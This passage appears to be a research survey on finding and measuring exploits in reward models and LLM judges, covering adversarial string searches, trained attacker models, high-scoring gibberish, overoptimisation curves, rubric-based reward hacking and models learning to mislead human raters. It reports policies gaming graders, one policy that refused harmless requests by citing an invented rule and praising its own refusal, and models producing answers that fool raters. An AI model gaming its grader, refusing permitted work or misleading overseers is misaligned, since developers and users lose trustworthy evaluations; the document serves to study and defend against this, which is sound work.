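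An attacker model can guess what a reward model favors by studying scored examples, even though there is no rubric to read. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model sets of responses with their scores and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. To test each guess, another model rewrote responses to change only that feature, as far as possible. The researchers kept the features that raised the reward model's score while making a strong model judge less likely to prefer the response. A model then proposed variations on these features, and the cycle repeated.

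The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Seventeen candidate features passed the filters, and ten of them replicated on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. One was extra space between words, which the search found by luck. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to a guess about spelling errors, then one about repeated words, and then one about spacing. The reward model penalised spelling errors and repeated words but rewarded the extra spacing.

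A more worrying result was that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details, whereas the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time. A finding like this describes a whole class of exploits in a sentence, so it is more useful than a list of bad responses for repairing the grader.

### Sampling many outputs and reading the top scorers

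An evaluator can also draw many outputs from the policy and send the highest-scoring ones to experts. This search requires only the grader's scores, and any exploit it finds is one the policy actually produces. However, finding rare exploits takes many samples. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one example of an exploit that occurs at rate *p*, the evaluator needs about 3/*p* outputs. That is 600 for an exploit that occurs once in 200 outputs and three million for one that occurs once in a million.

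The top-scoring outputs are worth checking separately because a grader that ranks outputs reasonably well overall may still choose badly among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

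*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of research agents. The judges were less accurate when picking a verified piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with one alternative at a time. So an evaluator should set the threshold *a* separately for each prompt, as Bukharin's group did with *T*, and needs a way to rank candidates that tie for the top score.

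### Searching the judge's own probabilities

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, attacked judges that answer with a single word, yes or no. Before it answers, such a judge computes a number for each word, *z*(yes) and *z*(no). It approves the response when

*F* = *z*(no) − *z*(yes)

is negative. With access to these numbers, an attacker can see how close each string comes to changing the verdict, and not just whether it does.

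The search uses the judge model to generate strings. The program gives the model a question and records the most probable first tokens of an answer. The program keeps the top 300, extends each by one token, keeps the 200 most probable results, and continues until it has five strings of seven tokens. After doing this for 50 questions, it inserts every string, of whatever length, into the full judging prompt as the response and keeps those that make *F* negative. The attacker doesn't need to supply any starting phrases. Because the strings come from a language model, they are much more like something a policy might produce than the jumbles of characters from older attacks.

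The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 pairs of judge and question set, the false-positive rate was above 90%. The ten handwritten answers from the earlier study averaged false-positive rates between 54% and 72% on three sets and did about as well as the search on the fourth, so this easier test had already exposed much of the weakness.

The 90% figure counts a question as soon as any string in the pool gets approval. It shows that an exploit exists for nearly every question, but doesn't measure how often a policy would write one. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the rate was 99.85% with a pool of 936 strings, but the best single string worked on only 32.7% of questions. These strings replaced the entire answer. When the researchers instead added strings to the end of a wrong answer, the rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge,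 a specialised mathematics judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models.

A search like this also produces false alarms. When Li and colleagues ran it directly on Omni-Judge, the grader approved 526 strings, but 491 of them contained the correct answer to one of the test questions. The other 35 were real exploits, and each worked on only one question.

A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a judge is safe from others. A specialised judge called General-Verifier approved fewer than 4% of answers made from strings found on other models, but for 32% of MATH questions it approved answers that imitated the layout of its own prompt.

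Many commercial judges do not reveal their probabilities, but an evaluator can search for strings that fool an open model and try them on other judges. A 70-billion-parameter grader rated 37.7% of poor responses at least 4 out of 5. With strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that share rose to 80.9%. However, Bukharin's group found that attacks on one reward model worked weakly or not at all on others.

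Reward models permit a related search. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, first trained a model on reversed human preferences, so that it would write bad responses. At each step they took its likeliest next tokens and chose the one with the highest value of

reward + α × log(probability of the token),

where the second term keeps the text readable. This worked well for finding good responses that the reward model underrated. For bad responses with high scores, which are the exploits of interest here, cheaper methods such as random edits were about as effective.

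### Training an attacker

In reinforcement learning, a model does the search and learns from its successes. Bukharin's group used the formula above as the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model to attack three leading reward models. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each method without knowing which method produced them. They confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on the three targets. When the group instead trained an ordinary policy for too long on the target's scores, the annotators confirmed between 18% and 24%, because most of the responses were still decent.

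Each target had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Using a model instead of people to confirm the attacks could have missed many of them. On the target where people confirmed 83% of the attacks, Llama 405B confirmed 24%. Training one attacker took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

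Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, did without the second reward model by making every output worthless. Their attacker writes a response as usual, but a fixed table then replaces each token with another. The reward model receives a mixture of word fragments, code and several languages, and its score for this text is the attacker's only training signal. The attacker does not need access to the reward model's internals. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

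The researchers mainly targeted the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the spacing fault. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 new prompts with eight responses each.

| Responses | Mean reward | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first replacement table | +33.64 | 97.6% |
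| Gibberish, second replacement table | +43.78 | 100% |

The row for random tokens rules out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. Training was essential. Before training, responses passed through the second table averaged −18.15, and about 1% of them beat the reference. Length also mattered, at least with the first table. Responses cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, and the average exceeded +30 only at the full 2,048, so a test with short outputs would have missed the problem. Both tables also worked against a Qwen version of the reward model, where at least 92% of responses beat GPT-5's.

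Attackers may also learn behaviors that their reward doesn't encourage. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker they trained to game code rewards also became more sycophantic.

### Do unnatural exploits matter?

A developer may reasonably dismiss these results because no policy will answer a question about graduate school with fragments of code in five languages. Training starts from a model that writes fluent text and usually penalises the policy for moving far from that model. If the policy never produces an exploit, the exploit never earns a reward, and the time spent on it would be better spent on faults that do occur.

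A policy produced the first of the handwritten exploits without any help, so they are a poor example for this argument. To test the matter directly, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and never showed it an attack string. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong ones. Five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on school arithmetic. In the worst run, the judge wrongly approved 5,629 answers.

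The researchers examined all 13,190 wrongly approved answers from the 20 runs. In 88% of them, the policy had written nothing. Fewer than about 2% imitated the formatting of a chat conversation, a type of string the search had also found. So the policy did discover exploits by itself, but mostly the simplest one, which an evaluator could have found by submitting a blank answer.

Results for two other judges show how poorly the constructed attacks predicted what would happen in training:

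| Judge | Questions on which a constructed string won approval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% on all four sets | 8 of 20 collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 96% to 99.8% on three sets, 49% on the fourth | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | Under 4% on all four sets | 5 of 5 collapsed |

Omni-Judge's weakness was real, but the small policy never generated the strings that would have exploited it. General-Verifier failed in a way the search had not covered. When an answer broke off before reaching a result, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the answer.

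Constructed attacks can still be useful, even though the objection is right that their false-positive rate is not a forecast. After the researchers trained Qwen3-30B to reject the strings they had found, none of 20 new runs collapsed, and approvals of blank answers fell from 11,594 to 74. The strings and the blank answers seem to have exploited the same weakness in the grader. However, the retraining data also contained ordinary wrong answers, which may have contributed to the improvement.

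A more capable policy may also gain less from exploits. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge approved between 96 and 191 wrong answers, and none reached the threshold for collapse. The larger model could solve more problems, so it earned reward more often without exploits.

High-scoring gibberish is the hardest exploit to defend as a practical concern, and none of these runs produced anything like it. It hardly matters if a developer only picks the best of 100 outputs from a fixed model. It matters more in a long training run with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, because reinforcement learning can reach text that was very unlikely at the start if the score rises along the way. Even then, the invented details that Wang and colleagues found the same reward model scoring highly are a more urgent problem, because a policy can write them from the start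 of training. An evaluator can compute how probable each exploit is under the policy that will be trained and fix the likelier ones first.

### Spending a limited expert budget

A search may leave thousands of candidates when experts have time to review only a hundred. Many don't need expert review, because anyone can see that a blank page or a string of code fragments is worthless, and a program can discard candidates that contain the correct answer by accident. Expert time is better spent on outputs that look competent.

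The evaluator should rank the remaining candidates by the grader's score, because selection and training favor the highest-scoring outputs. Disagreement with a second grader can break ties, but only if it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among responses built by their attacker (−0.70).

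The right test of a ranking is how many errors it places in the part that experts will read. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared two ways of flagging a judge's likely mistakes in mathematics. One used the judge's own confidence, and the other used a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations. If experts reviewed the 5% of verdicts flagged as most likely to be wrong, the classifier would catch more of the errors than confidence would in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The classifier was less accurate on problems from a different source, so an evaluator would have to retrain it for each new kind of task.

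Reviewing near-duplicates wastes effort. In Li's experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the 70 most effective strings together worked on 71% of questions, but the best 20 alone worked on 65.6%, because the strings mostly succeeded on the same questions. Adding the less effective strings raised the total to 99.85%. If candidates are grouped by the fault they exploit, the evaluator learns more from one or two per group than from the top hundred overall. Wang and colleagues found that, with a few hundred candidates, a language model did this grouping more accurately than standard text-similarity measures.

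Some of the budget should go to outputs chosen at random. Suppose that 5,050 outputs from a policy all score above the threshold, and that experts read the 50 highest scorers and a random 50 of the other 5,000. They find 20 exploits in the top group and one in the random group. Each random review represents 100 outputs, so the estimated total is

20 + 1 × 100 = 120,

or 2.4% of the outputs. The estimate is rough because so much depends on a single find, but without the random group there would be no basis for one at all. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) makes the same point for a more elaborate method. Its estimates stayed valid even when the simulated model judges were biased or failed together, because they relied on random human checks. No such rate exists for outputs that an attacker built, since their number depends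 on how long the attacker searched.

Reviewers should also see the known-good controls, ideally high-scoring outputs for the same prompts, because if they know that every item is a suspected exploit, they will look for reasons to reject it. They should not see the score, the name of the model or the method that produced the output. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) did much of this in labelling 540 outputs to tune a model judge. It balanced the sample across models, languages and the judge's initial scores, and hid the scores and model names during labelling. Bukharin's annotators could also mark two responses as equally good, so they did not have to invent a difference.

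## Training a model against the grader and watching what it learns

Training a model against a grader is a search for high-scoring outputs, even if nobody intends to test the grader. Unlike an attacker's search, it does not use the value *v*(*y*), but the policy still moves towards an exploit whenever the exploit is easier to reach than honest work that scores as well.

An evaluator can do a trial run by training a policy against the grader and saving a copy of it (a checkpoint) at regular intervals. A more trusted reference then grades each checkpoint's answers. The trial shows which exploits this policy finds and roughly when it finds them, and constructed attacks predict both poorly. However, the trial is slow and expensive.

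### How much optimisation a grader can take

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave to the policies' outputs.

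They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. For each response the optimised policy writes, the calculation divides the response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models are identical, and log 2, or about 0.69, if every response the policy writes has become twice as probable as before.

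With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-*n* selection: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *n* is the number of responses from which the reward model picks the best. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks as optimisation continues. The researchers fitted α and β to their data separately for each method.

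Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n* selection. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. It falls to 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75 at *d* = 3 and to zero at *d* = 4. The KL divergence, *d*², is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for best-of-*n* selection, so the peak is reached by picking the best of about 147 responses, and *d* = 3 by picking the best of about 22,000. A developer who increased *n* from 147 to 22,000 would therefore get worse answers even though the grader's scores rose.

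The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches about 1.36 at *d* ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* ≈ 7.4. These distances are not comparable with those for best-of-*n*, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score, the two methods looked much more alike.

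A decline is more informative than a disappointing gain. Suppose that a reward model's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score would then bring, on average,

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

points of value. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. Choosing higher scores would bring less than promised, but it would never make the outputs worse. The gold score did fall, so noise of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation. Consistent errors that a policy can find and repeat would produce such a decline.

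In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but did not change the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work extended the curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the second formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain is at most

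σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the braces is smaller sets the limit. Once the data term is the smaller one, each further unit of KL divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to be of any use. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the gold score.

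Rubric scores can rise and fall in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the usual way, with nothing left out. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge graded the model's answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve, so it can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose.

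### One policy, a weak judge and a strong one

Such curves show that training has gone wrong but not which outputs are responsible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) traced the problem to individual criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a model judge marked as met. In each subject they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper, which is partly why developers still use judges like it.

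The reference was a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel marked the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in reward came from the judging. The comparison covered 300 test prompts in each subject, at checkpoints 25 training iterations apart.

They then asked how much of the policy's newly earned credit was undeserved. For each prompt and criterion, let *w* be the criterion's weight. Let *N* = 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let *J* = 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise *N* and *J* are 0. Then

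exploitation rate = Σ*wNJ* / Σ*wN*.

If a policy newly earns credit on criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. Counting only new credit excludes the mistakes the judge already made on the untrained model.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong credits as a share of all marks before training | Exploitation rate during training |
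|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, about one in ten of the weak judge's marks on medical answers was an undeserved credit. During training, the undeserved share of new credit rose from 39% to about two-thirds. The 39% is hard to interpret because marks near the borderline can change by chance from one checkpoint to the next. The rise is better evidence that the policy was learning to get undeserved credit from the judge.

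Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, support this reading. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rates of policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

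A language model sorted all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs by the reason for the mistake. They fell into three kinds of similar size:

| How the judge misapplied the criterion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three explained symptoms, and the answer explains two |
| It treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a test but never gives the required reason |
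| It matched the topic and not the precise claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses the right drug but not the effect that the criterion names |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more of the answers on which the judge already made mistakes, and no new types of error appeared.

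The panel also makes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and scientific experts, using a measure on which 100 is perfect and passes and fails count equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge just over 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, so an exploitation rate of 15–28% under the strong judge is poor evidence of hacking. The rising rate under the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel error, because the panel's standard did not change during training.

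The researchers call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if the three rarely make the same mistake, which Kohli's experiment with nine judges gives reason to doubt. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

### A warning that needs no panel

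Three strong models marking every criterion at every checkpoint cost a lot. The same study proposes a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which it computes from the policy's own probabilities. The evaluator shows the policy a question together with the rubric and lets it write an answer. The evaluator then computes the average log-probability per token of this answer twice, once with the rubric in view and once without:

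gap = (average without the rubric) − (average with the rubric).

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answer with the rubric in view. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training.

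The method works only if the policy can write good answers when given the rubric. This policy could do so even before training, when the panel scored its medical answers 0.75 if written with the rubric and 0.25 if written without it. The gap therefore measured how far the policy was from a fairly steady, high-quality target. When the policy learned other ways to score well with the weak judge, it stopped approaching that target. An evaluator also needs access to the policy's probabilities, which the developer has but an outside tester may not.

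A more serious limitation is that the target answer is written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse, and this seems to have happened in the runs with the strong judge.

### Correct marking of an incomplete rubric

At the end of the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

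The judges also rated each answer without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something made up 8.6%. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others.

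Longer answers also contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. Answers that met more inclusion criteria had more false claims in total, but not a higher proportion of them. A patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more errors.

This evidence is correlational. Length, inclusion and errors rose together, but nobody retrained the policy with a better-balanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear. The judges without a rubric were also instructed to rate a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so different instructions might have produced a figure well below 78.4%. On HealthBench's questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

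A stronger judge still prevented much of the drop in quality. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. The drop that remained with the strong judge is probably due to the rubrics.

### Misapplied or missing?

When an evaluator finds an exploit in rubric grading, the next step is to find out whether the judge misapplied a criterion or whether the rubric lacked one. With all three quantities on the same scale, the excess score splits into two parts:

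score − value = (score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − value).

An invented rubric for a question about headaches gives 4 points for saying that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care, 3 for explaining three warning signs, and 3 for advising a visit to a doctor. The training judge gives an answer all 10 points. A careful marker using the same rubric gives it 7, because it explains only two warning signs. A physician would give it 2 out of 10, because it also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Of the 8 excess points, 3 come from the judge misapplying the warning-signs criterion and 5 from the rubric having no criterion for dangerous advice.

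A perfect judge would remove only the 3 points that come from accepting two warning signs as three. The other 5 would remain because no criterion mentions doses. Adding a criterion about doses would address those 5 points but would not correct the judge's error.

Experts rarely grade on the rubric's own scale, so in practice the evaluator compares verdicts:

| Check | Misapplied criterion | Missing criterion |
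|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge marks the same answer with the same rubric | It withdraws some of the credit | It confirms the credit |
| Experts judge the answer without the rubric | They may or may not object | They object to something that no criterion covers |
| Self-internalization gap during training | Tends to stop closing | May keep closing |

Many exploits will involve both faults, as the headache answer does. Sometimes a criterion covers the flaw in an output but carries so little weight that the policy gains by ignoring it, and the evaluator can treat this like a missing criterion. The distinction also applies to test suites, but a program runs each test exactly as written, so the fault nearly always lies in what the tests check.

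### Planting a bias to date the onset of hacking

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when the policy started to exploit the judge, so it is hard to say whether a monitoring method gave a timely warning. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the bias themselves. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge grades the answer normally, and a second checks it for a particular feature, such as praise of itself. The policy's reward is

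reward = normal score + α*b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

The researchers use two measurements to determine when hacking starts. The first is the average gap between the reward and the normal score. This gap is the bonus, so its average equals α times the share of answers with the feature. With α = 0.5, an average gap of 0.2 means that 40% of answers have it. The second measurement is how common the feature is among the highest-scoring answers. Hacking is taken to start at the first step where both measurements, after smoothing, exceed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs and report the most frequent starting step along with the full range.

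They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task with four different biases. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (training step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
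| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A particular layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. When the ratio is above 1, successful answers have the feature more often, so training that rewards success also spreads the feature. Within each task, runs with a higher ratio began hacking earlier. But there were only six runs, and the pattern is weaker across tasks, since the run with the highest ratio began hacking later than two others.

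Once the model had discovered a bias, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. An evaluator who checks a model every 200 steps could therefore see almost no sign of an easy exploit at one check and find it in most answers at the next.

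Hacking the grader also left the model worse than it was before training. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, but rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

Because Wang and colleagues knew when each onset occurred, they could test monitoring methods that use only prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. They built an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because self-praise in an answer looks suspicious only when compared with earlier answers that lack it.

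Real biases will be harder to find than planted ones, because a planted bonus rewards one feature that a second judge can easily recognise, whereas a real judge has many overlapping weaknesses. A planted bias is still a useful check on the monitoring. If an evaluator's usual procedure misses a bias they planted, they have little reason to trust the procedure when it detects no hacking.

### Getting a description of the exploit in words

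A trained policy stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, so the evaluator has to infer an exploit from examples. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, avoid this by optimising written instructions and leaving the model unchanged. One model attempts the tasks using the instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then proposes new instructions. The program keeps those that raise the reward. If the reward has a weakness, the instructions are likely to describe it eventually.

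The researchers tried this on three flawed rewards. One gave credit for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users. The optimised instructions stated this difference explicitly. After reinforcement learning on the same reward, the model's written reasoning rarely gave it as the reason. Across the three tasks, when a model exploited the flaw often, a monitor found the strategy more reliably in optimised instructions than in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needed between 20 and 160 times as many attempts at the tasks as the search for instructions did.

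The comparison favours written instructions to some extent. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits so simple that a model could carry them out without reasoning, and in most runs they told the stronger model to look for weaknesses in the reward. Telling it to do so is an advantage when testing a grader. But the method probably misses exploits that are hard to put into words, such as the high-scoring gibberish that a trained attacker can find. It makes sense as a first trial before a full training run because it takes little compute.

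### When the policy fools the reference too

All these methods depend on a reference that the policy does not fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the policy does fool the reference. The reference was a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which graded about 164,000 answers. The researchers used these grades to train smaller judges, some of which gave a score immediately while others reasoned first. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies.

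Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason eventually earned nearly the maximum score from that judge, while its score from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. All 100 inspected answers followed this pattern. The score curves alone would have made the training look successful. The researchers had already added warnings about such tricks to the judge's instructions, and further changes didn't help.

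The trick also worked on a judge that had no role in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower, so not every run finds an exploit this powerful.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. Giving the non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt raised its score to 89.7, but the policies trained with it still hacked it in the usual way.

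The reasoning judges' training may explain this, because they had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this step, the policies' gold scores fell, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. The imitating judges probably picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. An evaluator should therefore avoid a reference that helped train the grader. A sudden late rise in the reference's score is also a good reason to stop and read some answers.

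### Human raters with little time

Models can learn to fool people too, though the best-known evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards designed to resemble human approval and then asked people to judge the answers. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each answer to a programming problem, and could write and run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

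Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but the raters approved more of them. With a reward model built for the task, their false-positive rate on the story questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. To make the comparison fair, these rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied even more on their tests. Carelessness doesn't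 explain the raters' mistakes, since they spent slightly more time on these programs than on the original model's.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. For the programming tasks, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

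The critics then reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, the reward still didn't rise while accuracy fell, although the policy learned very little. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that people with little time cannot check long documents either. This is a reasonable defence of studying such conditions, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that the inputs were shortened.

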